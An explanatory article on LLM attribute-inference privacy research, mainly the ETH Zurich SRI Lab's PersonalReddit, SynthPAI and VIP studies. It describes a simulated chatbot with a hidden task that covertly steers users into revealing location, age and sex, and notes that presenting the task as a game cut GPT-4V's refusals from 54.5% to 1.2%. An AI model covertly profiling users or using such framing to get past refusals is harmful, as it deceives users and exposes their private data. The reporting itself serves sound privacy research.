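# How language models infer personal attributes from text: the ETH Zurich SRI Lab's privacy research

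## How a language model infers personal details from ordinary text

Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person, such as their age, home city or income, from text that may not state it. People make similar inferences all the time from an accent or a remark about school fees. In 2023 four computer scientists at ETH Zurich, Robin Staab, Mark Vero, Mislav Balunović and Martin Vechev, showed that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can do this from ordinary online comments, with no special training and at very low cost. Vechev leads their group, the SRI Lab (Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems Lab), which is part of the university's Department of Computer Science and works on the security, privacy and reliability of machine learning.

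In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave nine language models comments by real users of Reddit, a discussion site where most people write under pseudonyms. They asked the models to infer the users' age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4, was right on its first guess about 85% of the time. Neither a commercial anonymization tool nor the models' safety training reliably prevented these inferences. Staab and colleagues also simulated chatbots that coax such details out of their users. They shared their data with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google before publishing, and presented the work at ICLR 2024, a major machine learning conference.

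### Memorization and inference

Until then, most research on the privacy of language models dealt with memorization, a model's ability to repeat passages from its training data. Training sets contain large parts of the internet, including private details, and a model given the start of a passage will sometimes continue it word for word. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues illustrate this in their slides on *SynthPAI*, a later dataset from the lab, with a fictional Mr. Bud whose address is in the training data. When someone types the first few words of the sentence containing the address, the model fills in the street number. Such attacks also work on commercial systems. A Stanford lecture on privacy describes researchers who spent $200 on ChatGPT queries and recovered over 10,000 training examples, including a dozen items of personally identifying information.

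It is unclear how much private material usually comes out this way. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) re-examines strings that earlier work had listed as memorized by Pythia-1B, a small open model. The strings were licence agreements, book passages, code and predictable patterns, and contained no sensitive personal information. This finding covers only one small model, so it may not hold for larger ones.

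A model can only repeat memorized text that was in its training data, so it can't yet repeat the posts of someone who started posting last week. It can still infer details about that person by applying general knowledge to text it is given at the moment of use. That text can be an hour old, or come from a private chat log that no developer ever had.

If GPT-4 had seen the Reddit comments during training, some of its right answers might have come from recall rather than inference. To check, Staab and colleagues took the 720 comments of at least 100 tokens (the word fragments that models process), gave the models the first part of each, and compared the continuation with the real final 50 tokens. They read every close match by hand and found two well-known jokes, thirteen web addresses, a meme, a paragraph of law and a calculation, all of which probably occur in many places online. They could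 not run the check on Anthropic's Claude models. The check also detects only verbatim recall, so it would miss a model that had absorbed the gist of a user's history, though that seems unlikely for randomly drawn pseudonymous accounts.

Research has mostly focused on memorization. In *Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) reviewed 1,322 privacy papers from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 and found that 92% dealt with memorized training data or cryptographic protection of users' chats. The remaining 8% or so covered attribute inference, leaks through AI agents, and the gathering of scattered facts from the web. Capable chatbots didn't exist for much of that decade, so the count somewhat overstates how lopsided current research is. The paper also draws a useful distinction between the model's role as a data store in memorization and as an "inference engine"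 in attribute inference.

### From a hook turn to Melbourne

Staab and colleagues open with a single comment on a post about daily commutes. The commenter complains about a "nasty intersection on my commute" and about always getting stuck there "waiting for a hook turn". The commenter doesn't name a place and didn't intend to reveal one.

The word "commute" places the intersection between the writer's home and job, which rules out a holiday memory. "Always", in the present tense, shows that the routine is current. Waiting for a turn suggests that the writer is driving. These details would fit many millions of people, and nearly all the narrowing comes from the last two words, "hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn made from the left-hand lane. The driver enters the junction, waits at its far side until the lights change for the cross street, and then completes the turn. Central Melbourne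 uses it to keep turning cars off the tram tracks, and few other cities require it. GPT-4 answered Melbourne and gave the hook turn as its reason.

This inference is only probable. Cyclists make hook turns all over Australia, so a cyclist in Brisbane could have written the same sentence. A second comment about trams or a local football club would make the location much more certain, which is why the attack that worries Staab and colleagues starts from everything a user has posted.

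The paper's examples are invented to protect real users, but they are closely modelled on real comments. They require different kinds of knowledge to interpret. One commenter remembers watching the 1969 moon landing while in first grade. First-graders are about six, so the commenter was about 60 in 2023. Another describes taking the Swiss school-leaving exam at 18 or 19 and then doing an obligatory "RS" before university. RS stands for *Rekrutenschule*, the army's basic training, and Switzerland conscripts only men, which suggests the commenter is male. A third comment points to Singapore, largely through slang such as "kaypoh" and "leh".

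The model can make these inferences without prior knowledge of the person. It uses public facts about traffic rules, school ages and conscription that it learned in training, and no developer would delete those as private. Removing personal data from the training set, the obvious remedy for memorization, therefore does almost nothing to prevent inference.

### Free text inference as a formal setting

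In the basic version of the attack, which Staab and colleagues call free text inference, an adversary feeds a person's existing writing to a model and asks for that person's attributes. The adversary holds a dataset $D$ of pairs $(u, t)$, where $u$ is a user and $t$ is text that the user wrote. Such a dataset could come from a scraped forum or leaked messenger logs. The true value of attribute $a$ for user $u$ is $u^a$. For the user in the paper's illustration, $u^{\mathrm{LOC}}$ is Melbourne, $u^{\mathrm{AGE}}$ is 47 and $u^{\mathrm{SEX}}$ is female.

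The adversary turns each text into a prompt with two components:

$$P_{\mathcal{A}_1}(t) = (S, P), \qquad P = (\text{Prefix} \;\; F_{\mathcal{A}_1}(t) \;\; \text{Suffix})$$

Here $S$ is the system prompt, a standing instruction that sets the model's role, and $P$ is the message itself. The function $F_{\mathcal{A}_1}$ only formats the text, for instance as a list of comments. The prefix and suffix are the same for every user. The model $\mathcal{M}$ then returns a set of attributes with values:

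$$\mathcal{M}(P_{\mathcal{A}_1}(t)) = \{(a_j, v_j)\}_{1 \le j \le k}$$

A pair counts as a success when $v_j$ matches $u^{a_j}$. In the experiments, the model also had to give its reasoning for each pair, and the explanation about hook turns comes from that reasoning.

The fixed wrapper stops the adversary from adding outside information about a user, such as the result of a database query, so any correct answer must come from the text and what the model already knows. For the same reason, the researchers left out forum names in the Reddit experiments, since a forum called Houston would point to a user's location. The wrapper also makes the attack easy to repeat, because it can be reused on thousands of users without extra thought.

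The system prompt tells the model to act as an experienced investigator of online profiles. The message then presents the task as a guessing game, explains that one author wrote all the comments, names the attributes to guess and lists the comments with their dates. The dates matter because the model has to give the author's age at the time of writing. The message ends by asking the model to reason step by step about both the content and the language, then give three ranked guesses for each attribute in a format that a script can read. For income, education, sex and relationship status, the model chooses from a list of options, such as five income bands, while locations and occupations are free text. The prompt contains nothing technical and no worked examples, and it covers all of a user's attributes at once.

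### What changed from author profiling

Researchers have long worked on inferring people's traits from their writing, a task called author profiling. The usual method starts with texts labeled with a known trait of the writer. A program converts each text into features, such as how often certain words occur, and a classifier learns which features go with which label. Predicting a different trait requires new labels and retraining.

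Earlier methods were limited by the supply of labeled data. Most labels came from PAN, a yearly digital forensics competition that ran profiling tasks from 2013 to 2018. Its datasets consist largely of tweets and cover one to three attributes per author, commonly gender and age, so the field mostly studied those two. An adversary with an off-the-shelf language model doesn't need to collect labeled data or train a model, and can switch from inferring age to inferring income by changing a few words in the prompt.

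Staab and colleagues ran two side experiments to test whether this convenience reduced accuracy. Both used GPT-4 and gave it no training examples.

The researchers first tested GPT-4 on the English tweets from the PAN 2018 competition, which has 100 tweets per author and gender as the only label. GPT-4 classified 1,715 of 1,900 authors correctly, or 90.2%. The best competition result using only English text was 82.21%, from a specialized model trained on 3,000 labelled authors. The test sets differ because the researchers had no access to the official one and drew a sample of the same size from the public training data. Their check for memorized text covered the Reddit comments but not these tweets. Still, sampling error on 1,900 authors is only a little over one percentage point either way, and the top three competition entries were within 1.2 points of one another, so a gap of eight points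 is hard to attribute to chance.

The second experiment used 2018 US census records of New York residents born outside the country, rather than free-form writing. The researchers turned each record into a few plain sentences with details such as where the person lives and what they earn, left out one entry, and asked GPT-4 to guess it. They compared GPT-4 with XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, which they trained separately for each attribute on about 100,000 rows. On a test set of 1,000 people, GPT-4 clearly beat the baseline of always guessing the most common answer on all five attributes. It came close to XGBoost on place of birth, income and gender, but not on race and education.

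The census result shows that part of the inference rests on rough statistics about who lives where and which jobs pay what. A model can fall back on these when a text contains no specific clue such as a hook turn, but inference from them can become stereotyping. In one of the paper's simulated chats, GPT-4 treated a user's shovelling of snow off the driveway as a hint that the user was a man. The user's profile was male, but guesses like this can raise average accuracy and still be wrong about everyone who doesn't fit the pattern.

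### Why a guessed age or city matters

Privacy researchers call attributes such as age and city quasi-identifiers, because they help to single a person out when combined. In the best-known demonstration, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical record of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts. According to AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, she needed only his date of birth, gender and ZIP code, which she matched against a voter list.

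*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) uses a list of 54,805 voters as an example. Two genders, five ZIP codes and every possible birthday over a hundred years make 365,000 combinations, far more than there are voters, so most combinations that occur will belong to one person. The Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project* reports Sweeney's estimate that ZIP code, gender and date of birth are likely to be unique for 87% of US residents. The figure is 53% with town in place of ZIP code, and 18% with county. The 87% estimate may be too high. Golle repeated the calculation on the 2000 census in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%.

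Staab and colleagues rely on Sweeney's figure of about half the population to argue that inferred attributes could lead to a name. But that figure depends on a full date of birth, and a language model that reads someone's comments usually infers only an age. With ages in whole years, Sweeney's voter list has 1,000 possible combinations instead of 365,000, or about 55 voters for each. A model is also more likely to find the city than the ZIP code. Location, sex and age will therefore often leave many candidates, and narrowing them down takes an occupation, a degree or some other detail. An unusual job in a small town might be enough. Staab and colleagues did not try to identify anyone by name in the 2023 study, but they say a malicious person could do so with public records, in order to link a name to what the posts reveal about, for example, mental health.

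Under European law, information can be personal data even if it doesn't name anyone. Article 4 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Identification can be indirect, through location data, an online identifier or factors specific to someone's economic, cultural or social identity. The European Commission's *Definitions of “personal data” and “processing”* adds that separate pieces of information count if they can identify a particular person when combined, and that pseudonymized data remain personal as long as someone can use them to re-identify the person. On this reading, all eight attributes in the study can be personal data, even when the account has a pseudonym such as "throwaway123". Staab and colleagues consider the American definitions less rigorous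 but think they also cover the attributes.

Whether a person is identifiable depends partly on technology. Korff (2025), in *The Data Protection Officer's GDPR Handbook*, presents the definition alongside the GDPR's Recital 26, which requires considering the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, including their cost and the time they take. If a model does in seconds what used to take an investigator half an hour, more text plausibly falls under the law even though the law's wording hasn't changed.

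The EU's definition of personal data has been in dispute since November 2025, when the European Commission proposed narrowing it in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, data would no longer necessarily count as personal just because someone could use them to identify an individual. In October 2026, the member states agreed to keep the existing definition, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had yet to settle its position. In July, Marina Kaljurand, one of the lawmakers leading its work on the package, had opposed changing the definition, according to Tar (2026) in *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*.

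## How accurate and how cheap the inference is

GPT-4's score of about 85% comes from one dataset, PersonalReddit. Staab and colleagues built it because existing collections covered too few attributes. It holds 520 real Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments written between 2012 and early 2016. The lab has not released the dataset because it wants to protect the people in it.

### How the researchers built PersonalReddit

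The researchers started with an archive of more than a billion Reddit posts. They kept comments from 381 subreddits, Reddit's topical forums, that seemed likely to reveal at least one of the eight attributes. GPT-4 suggested the forums and a person pruned the list, which includes forums for cities such as Houston, for trades such as plumbing and nursing, and for mothers, teenagers and divorced men. These forums contained about 50 million comments by 1.6 million users, from which the researchers drew profiles at random. They limited each profile to about 3,000 tokens, or four and a half pages, so that it would fit every model's input limit. The average profile has 11 comments.

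Two of the paper's authors did all the labelling, so that no contractor would see the data. They read each user's comments and noted every attribute they could work out. Unlike the models, they could see the forum names and use a search engine for hard cases.

Each label has a certainty rating and a hardness score, both from 1 to 5. The evaluation used only labels with a certainty of at least 3 ("quite certain"), which cut the total from 1,184 to 1,066. On the hardness scale, level 1 means the text states the attribute outright, as in "I am 19 years old." Level 2 takes little deduction, and level 3 takes some thought. Level 4 usually requires a web search, and level 5 is hard even with one.

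One of the paper's invented examples appears at two difficulty levels. A commenter explains how to save on fares when commuting to near Stanley Park. Inferring Vancouver is level 2 when the comment opens with "here in the western capital of canada", and level 4 without those words, because a reader who doesn't know the park has to look it up. A level 5 example requires inferring Athens from the writer's remark that their mother used to push them around ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum.

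### What GPT-4 got right in 2023

GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5% of the 1,066 labels, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. Larger models generally did better. Meta's Llama-2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion. In 51 cases the labellers had needed the forum name to find the answer, and GPT-4 got many of these right from the text alone.

GPT-4's accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. The income figure rests on only 40 labels, so its margin of error is about 15 percentage points. Some of the income errors were near misses, as GPT-4 tended to rank "low income" ahead of "no income". When the researchers also counted its second guess, its accuracy on income rose to 87%.

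The researchers counted an age as correct if it was within five years of the label. They did not count "Ohio" as correct for someone from Cleveland, but recorded such answers separately as less precise. A script compared the answers with the labels, GPT-4 judged the free-text answers the script could not match, and a person reviewed the rest.

The mix of labels somewhat inflates GPT-4's 85.5% average. Sex accounts for 279 of the 1,066 scored labels, and a blind guess between two options is right about half the time. If all eight attributes counted equally, GPT-4's score would be about 81%. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026), a study of Reddit comments, recommends comparing a model with a baseline that always guesses the most common group, but the 85.5% figure comes without that comparison.

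Most of the labels were also easy. Of the original 1,184, the labellers rated 74% at level 1 or 2 and only 89 labels at level 4 or 5. About a quarter were at level 1, where the model only has to find a statement in the text. But easy labels don't explain the whole result. Across location, age, occupation, place of birth and income, GPT-4 scored 85.0% at level 1, 77.9% at level 3 and 84.2% at level 4. Staab and colleagues think level 4 suits a large model because it mostly tests knowledge, such as where people drink a particular local drink. The score fell to 69.2% at level 5, though only 13 labels were that hard. The results of the memorization check also make recall of the training data an unlikely explanation.

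### Labels that nobody confirmed

The labels are a careful human reader's inferences, which nobody checked with the Reddit users, so the 85.5% measures how often GPT-4 agreed with that reader.

The researchers labelled about a quarter of the dataset twice to see how far careful readers agree. Where both labellers were at least quite certain, they agreed on 222 of 246 labels, or 90%. They strongly disagreed on seven, for instance on whether someone was in a relationship. In the other 17, the labels mostly differed in precision, such as Boston and Massachusetts, or fell in neighbouring categories, such as divorced and single.

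This 90% is a better measure of human accuracy than the "human" bar in the paper's charts, which can't be wrong because the human labels are the answer key. The claim of near-human performance seems fair by this measure, especially since GPT-4 had no forum names or search engine. GPT-4 scored 92.7% on the 222 labels that two people agreed on. Some of its apparent errors were therefore probably errors or ambiguities in the labels, although the agreed labels are also likely to be easier.

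Two labellers and a model may all agree on a wrong answer, for example when someone jokes about being a grandfather or a woman writes in a way that readers associate with men. Researchers can avoid this by using what people say about themselves. *GraphProfiler* (2026) uses PANDORA, a collection of Reddit histories whose labels come from the tags users attach to their own names. *SPARC* (2026) describes RedDust, which labels over 300,000 Reddit users from their statements about themselves. But people misrepresent themselves online and sometimes share accounts, as *Hidden Signals in Language* notes. Self-reports also cover fewer attributes, and a method that collects only people who announce their age may miss those who try to hide it.

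### The guesses that did not count

The 520 profiles have eight attributes each, which makes 4,160 possible answers. The researchers scored 1,066 of them, or 26%. They didn't score any guesses the model made for the rest, because the labellers either found nothing or weren't certain enough.

GPT-4's 85% accuracy covers only the attributes that human labellers could infer from the text. An adversary doesn't have the labellers' list, so someone who asks for all eight attributes of a stranger may get eight answers without knowing which of them rest on evidence. Nobody measured how accurate the model would be across all eight. Its confirmed correct answers come to about 910, which is 22% of the 4,160 possible ones, or fewer than two per person. The true share must be higher, since some unscored guesses would also have been right, if only by chance.

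The choice of profiles probably raises the figures further. The profiles came from forums where people tend to talk about where they live or what they do, and according to the labelling guidelines, the goal was to collect profiles that contain personal information. A random Reddit user would probably reveal less per comment. However, the 3,000-token limit excluded prolific users, and someone with ten years of posts may reveal far more than anyone in this dataset.

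### The speed and cost calculation

Staab and colleagues report that GPT-4 was 240 times faster than human labellers and 100 times cheaper. The two labellers worked about eight hours a day for a week, a total of 112 hours. GPT-4 went through the same profiles in 27.5 minutes:

$$\frac{112 \times 60}{27.5} \approx 244$$

The script, however, sent eight requests at a time, while the human figure is the total time of people working on one profile at a time. Eight parallel workers running for 27.5 minutes use 220 minutes of machine time, so a single worker is about 30 times faster than a person. It might be faster still without OpenAI's usage limits, which slowed the parallel run. At the observed 5 to 20 seconds per profile, one worker would be 39 to 155 times faster than a person. Staab and colleagues defend their comparison because an adversary would have many profiles to process at once. That's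 reasonable, but the 240-fold speedup then depends on how many requests run in parallel, and it could be much higher with higher usage limits.

The cost figure is more informative, since running requests in parallel doesn't change the price per profile. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, the human labels cost about $2,240, or $4.31 per profile. GPT-4 cost about $20, or less than four cents per profile. At those rates, profiling all 1.6 million users in the filtered archive would have cost nearly $7 million with human labellers and about $62,000 with GPT-4. The human cost covered some extra work, since the labellers also rated certainty and hardness and looked things up. After the paper first appeared, OpenAI announced newer versions of GPT-4 at a third of the cost.

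### SynthPAI, a public substitute

Other researchers couldn't check these results on PersonalReddit, so the lab released 525 synthetic examples with the 2023 paper. Each is an invented person's answer to one question from a chatbot. GPT-4 scored 73.7% on them overall, with 94.7% at level 1 and 64.7% at level 5. The examples were a temporary substitute, since an answer to a single question doesn't look much like a forum thread.

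*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with SynthPAI, a simulated forum. GPT-4 first wrote 300 profiles, each with the eight attributes and a description of the person's writing style, and the researchers checked them by hand. They then set up one GPT-4 agent per profile to play that person. For each thread, GPT-4 wrote an opening post modelled on real Reddit topics. Agents whose characters would care about the topic took turns replying, guided by a formula that favoured prominent comments and exchanges they had already joined. They were instructed to write comments that strongly reflected their profiles without stating the attributes. Because language models tend to agree with everyone, the prompts also made some agents disagree. The simulation produced 7,823 comments in 103 threads.

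GPT-4 tagged the comments for attributes that a reader could infer, and a person reviewed every comment and corrected the tags. The researchers combined the tags for each profile and kept only those that matched the profile's true value, which left 1,110 of a possible 2,400 labels. SynthPAI, like PersonalReddit, therefore tests models only on attributes that a human reader could infer.

Before that last step, the human labels matched the true values 83% of the time. This comparison isn't possible for PersonalReddit because the true values are unknown. If its labels were as unreliable, about one in six would be wrong. The actual error rate may well be lower, because the PersonalReddit evaluation dropped uncertain labels and real people sometimes state their personal attributes outright.

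Yukhymenko and colleagues tested how realistic the synthetic comments were by showing 40 people a mix of real and synthetic ones and asking which were which. The participants were right 51.9% of the time, barely better than chance. They judged most comments to be human-written, including 79% of the synthetic ones and 83% of the real ones. However, they saw the comments one by one, and whole threads can look stranger. In a published sample thread about gender roles at work, one commenter after another remarks that academia, hospitality or some other field "isn't immune" to bias.

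Results on SynthPAI show the same main patterns as the 2023 study. Of 18 models, GPT-4 was again the most accurate, at 76%, with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus close behind. Larger models beat smaller ones from the same family, and accuracy mostly fell as hardness rose. Each model scored about ten points lower than on PersonalReddit. The table shows GPT-4's results on both datasets, with the number of labels for each attribute.

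| Attribute | PersonalReddit labels | GPT-4 accuracy | SynthPAI labels | GPT-4 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 279 | 97.8% | 141 | 92.8% |
| Location | 232 | 86.2% | 127 | 80.0% |
| Relationship status | 165 | 91.5% | 129 | 79.2% |
| Age | 120 | 78.3% | 148 | 69.4% |
| Education | 115 | 67.8% | 139 | 73.0% |
| Occupation | 74 | 71.6% | 232 | 73.9% |
| Place of birth | 41 | 92.7% | 36 | 88.0% |
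| Income | 40 | 62.5% | 158 | 66.7% |

Yukhymenko and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to real people sometimes giving their location, age and income in a single post, which the agents avoided. The mix of attributes seems to matter about as much. SynthPAI has far more labels for income and occupation, which are hard to infer, and far fewer for sex. With PersonalReddit's mix, GPT-4 would average about 81% on SynthPAI, which would close roughly half of the gap.

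One weakness is that GPT-4 was tested on comments it had written, with labels it had suggested. If the comments it wrote as a nurse or a Texan follow its own stereotypes, it may recognize these people more easily than it would real ones. The strong result for Claude 3 Opus, a different company's model, suggests that this isn't the main reason for the high scores, although models trained on similar text may share stereotypes. Another weakness is that the researchers shortened profiles that were too long for a model by removing comments without labels and keeping those with clues, which an adversary could not do.

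### Scores of newer models

SynthPAI has become the standard test. *Beyond PII* (2025) calls it the only publicly available dataset for personal attribute inference. Most later papers use it to test defences, but they usually also report how well a model infers attributes from unprotected text.

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report the most useful set of such scores in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs*. They used prompts adapted from the 2023 study, and collected and hand-labelled a new set of real Reddit comments.

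| Model | 525 synthetic examples | SynthPAI | New Reddit set |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.2% | 70.6% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.4% | 67.5% | 72.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.6% | 57.1% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.1% | 54.5% | 61.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 53.7% | 44.9% | 44.3% |

All of these scores are lower than those the lab reported for the original GPT-4: 73.7% on the synthetic examples, 76% on SynthPAI and 85.5% on real Reddit data. Papers differ in how they select test items, prompt models and grade answers, which affects scores so much that the gap doesn't show that models have got worse. *Retrieval-Confused Generation is a Good Defender for Privacy Violation Attack* (2025) reports 69.9% for GPT-3.5 on SynthPAI, 13 points more than in the table. That study filtered its questions so that the models' safety training would not interfere. It also reports 83.7% for Llama 3 70B, which scored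 below GPT-4's 76% in the lab's own test.

The new Reddit set is the closest to a replication of PersonalReddit, but it probably has only 70 labels, since every percentage reported for it corresponds to a whole number out of 70. With so few labels, the margin of error on GPT-4o's 78.6% would be about plus or minus ten points, so the result would be compatible with GPT-4's 85.5% on PersonalReddit.

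Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers. In Yan and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B beats the similarly sized Llama 2 7B on all three datasets, by ten points on SynthPAI. Models of this size run on a single graphics card, so an adversary can use one without going through a provider that might refuse the requests or notice a pattern in them. The newest commercial model in the table, Gemini 2.5 Pro, dates from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 may do considerably better.

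Among open models, size only roughly predicts accuracy. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues tested ten open models on the 525 synthetic examples. Larger models generally did better, but Google's Gemma-4-12B beat Alibaba's larger Qwen3-14B. This result needs some caution because the researchers also used Gemma-4-12B to grade the free-text answers, including its own.

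## Inference from conversations, photographs and web searches

In free text inference, the adversary has only what a person has already written. If none of the comments touch on age, the model has little evidence to infer it from. Because a chatbot can ask for missing information, Staab and colleagues defined a second setting, adversarial interaction, in which a chatbot with a hidden task steers a conversation so that the user reveals personal details.

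### A chatbot with a hidden task

The adversary runs the chatbot and writes its system prompt, which the user can't see. The prompt combines a public task $T_p$, such as being a helpful travel assistant, with a hidden task $T_h$, such as finding out where the user lives:

$$S = (T_p, T_h)$$

In round $i$, the user sends a message $m_i$, and the model produces a public reply $r_i^p$ for the user and a hidden note $r_i^h$ that only the operator sees. In the experiment, the note summarized what the model had worked out so far and gave the reasoning behind its next reply. The attack fails if the user notices the hidden task, so the model's questions have to pass for normal conversation.

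Testing this on real people would have raised serious ethical concerns, so the researchers had GPT-4 play both the chatbot and 20 invented users. The chatbot was told to be an engaging conversation partner while secretly trying to find out the user's location, age and sex. Its public role was modeled on Character.AI, a platform where people chat with invented characters. Each user had a synthetic profile, real examples from the hardest level of PersonalReddit to draw on, and instructions not to reveal the private details. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time overall, with 60.3% accuracy for location, 49.6% for age and 67.9% for sex.

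The 68% score for sex is weaker than it looks, because a chatbot that correctly inferred it in 36% of conversations and guessed at random in the rest would score the same. The location score is more impressive because location is harder to guess by chance. But with about 11 conversations per invented user, the 224 conversations cover at most 20 locations, so a few easy profiles could change the average a lot.

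Staab and colleagues consider these scores similar to GPT-4's on PersonalReddit and take that as a sign that the simulated users resemble real ones. Calling them similar seems generous, since the scores are 26 to 30 points lower on all three attributes. They are closer to GPT-4's 69% on the hardest PersonalReddit labels, as one might expect from simulated users told not to reveal personal information.

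Real users could reveal more or less than the simulated ones did. Most have not been told to hide their age and would probably mention it if the subject came up, but they can also get bored or suspicious and leave. Because one model played both sides, the chatbot may have recognized hints that a real person would not have given. The simulation shows that GPT-4 could pursue both tasks at once, but 59.2% is not an estimate of how often the attack would work on the public.

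### What ChatGPT stored about its users

ChatGPT's memory feature saves notes about users from one conversation for use in later ones. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined these notes for 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their chat histories under the GDPR and donated them for research. It found 2,050 notes, spread across 65 of the 80 users.

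Only 84 notes (4%) followed a request to remember something. ChatGPT saved the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by words such as "remember" and "store", so they will have missed some that users phrased differently, but probably too few to change the overall result.

About 28% of the notes contained personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a user's goals or fear of failure. About 7% contained data in the GDPR's specially protected categories, most often health. More than half of the participants had at least one such note, although OpenAI says in its documentation that ChatGPT is trained not to store sensitive information unprompted. These percentages are rough because GPT-4o sorted the notes, and on the two legal categories its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time in a sample of 100 notes.

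Most of this is record-keeping rather than inference, as 84% of the notes were based directly on what the user had said. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study, gives an example of an inferred note. A user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT noted that the user liked Nirvana, which the user had not said.

ChatGPT's notes resemble the hidden notes in the 2023 simulation, but users can read and delete them or switch the feature off. The study also offers no evidence that ChatGPT steers conversations to obtain them. The more practical worry is that anyone who gains access to an account finds many of its owner's attributes already written down, although the full chat history would reveal more. Dash and colleagues trained open models to imitate ChatGPT's note-taking and concluded that taking notes on every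 message would expose even more sensitive information.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) found much the same pattern in a larger study of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations, donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Over 95% of the stored notes had no matching request, although the researchers also searched for trigger words, so their study has the same limitation as the earlier one. An open model classified 21% of the conversations as containing personal health information. ChatGPT's notes sometimes recorded a passing symptom as a lasting diagnosis, which can make a note more sensitive and less accurate than the conversation it came from.

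OpenAI has since changed the system. InternetUA dates a more advanced version to January 2026, and Zaman and Hoque describe a newer design in which a background process draws on many conversations at once. The figures for individual notes may not apply to this design.

### Photographs that don't show their owner

People also reveal personal information in photos of their rooms, meals and desks. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (Tömekçe, Vero and colleagues, 2024) extends the SRI Lab's work to models that accept images as well as text. It illustrates the risk with a photo of a student's room. Nobody is visible, but the logo of the Green Bay Packers, a Wisconsin football team, hangs on the wall. GPT-4V, one such model, inferred that the occupant was likely from Wisconsin. Like the hook turn, the logo suggests a location but doesn't prove it, since the team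 has fans in other states.

Earlier image datasets mostly consisted of pictures of people, so the researchers built a new one, VIP, from images on Reddit. It has 554 labels for eight attributes, the same ones as in PersonalReddit except that the place where the photo was taken replaces place of birth. The researchers labelled each image without looking at the rest of the profile, then read the poster's last 100 comments and dropped any label that conflicted with them. PersonalReddit had no second source to check its labels against. The check on VIP will have caught only some of the errors, because many people never mention their income or education in 100 comments. The lab has not released VIP either.

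GPT-4V was right on 77.6% of the labels, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. The table compares it with Google's Gemini Pro and CogAgent-VQA, the best of the five open models tested.

| Attribute | Labels | GPT-4V | CogAgent-VQA | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 128 | 94.5% | 80.5% | 52.3% |
| Place of image | 92 | 79.3% | 63.0% | 87.0% |
| Age | 82 | 74.4% | 67.1% | 56.1% |
| Income | 82 | 46.3% | 50.0% | 46.3% |
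| Location | 77 | 87.0% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Education | 36 | 77.8% | 52.8% | 63.9% |
| Occupation | 31 | 77.4% | 71.0% | 51.6% |
| Relationship status | 26 | 69.2% | 61.5% | 26.9% |

In the location scores, an answer counted as correct if it named the right country, a looser standard than for PersonalReddit. When the researchers required the state or city wherever the label gave one, GPT-4V's accuracy fell from 87% to 58% on location and from 79% to 35% on the place of the image.

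The 94.5% for sex is harder to interpret. Without a person in the picture, the labeller and the model both have to rely on belongings and furniture, so the labels and the model's answers may reflect the same stereotypes about men's and women's bedrooms. The comments will have exposed some wrong labels, but a man whose room looks like a woman's to most people may never have received a label. Gemini Pro often answered that it couldn't infer sex without a person in the image, which lowered its accuracy here but is arguably the more sensible answer.

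A small share of the dataset, 54 labels, comes from images that show part of a person, such as a hand or a reflection. GPT-4V scored 88.9% on these labels and 76.4% on the rest, so including them raises its overall score only slightly.

GPT-4V had some protection against such questions. When the researchers asked directly for an attribute, it refused 54.5% of the time and was right in only 20.6% of all cases. When they presented the task as a game, as in the 2023 text experiments, refusals fell to 1.2% and accuracy rose to 76%. Refusals account for only part of the gap, because GPT-4V was right less than half the time even when it answered the direct question. A test that uses direct questions can therefore make a model look safer than it is. An adversary could also avoid refusals by using an open model such as CogAgent-VQA, though its overall accuracy was lower, at 66.4%.

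Tömekçe and colleagues also let GPT-4V choose parts of an image to enlarge, such as a wall with a letter too small to read. This raised its stricter location score from 58% to 65%. Processing the whole dataset without this step cost $12, compared with about $1,400 for the human labelling.

The seven models ranked in nearly the same order on VIP as on MMMU, a general test of image understanding. Seven is a small sample, but the result fits the lab's earlier findings with text, where larger models usually did better. If the pattern holds, developers can't easily improve a model's understanding of images without also improving its ability to profile the people who post them. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are far more capable.

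### From attributes to a name

In the studies described so far, the model was given comments or photos that someone else had chosen. An agent, a language model that can use tools such as web search, can gather the material itself. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoProfiler, a system that collects a pseudonymous user's public activity and extracts personal attributes from it. AutoProfiler worked over 120 times faster than human profilers at about a fiftieth of the cost, and it clearly outperformed earlier methods on SynthPAI. Its output is still a list of attributes, which may fit many people.

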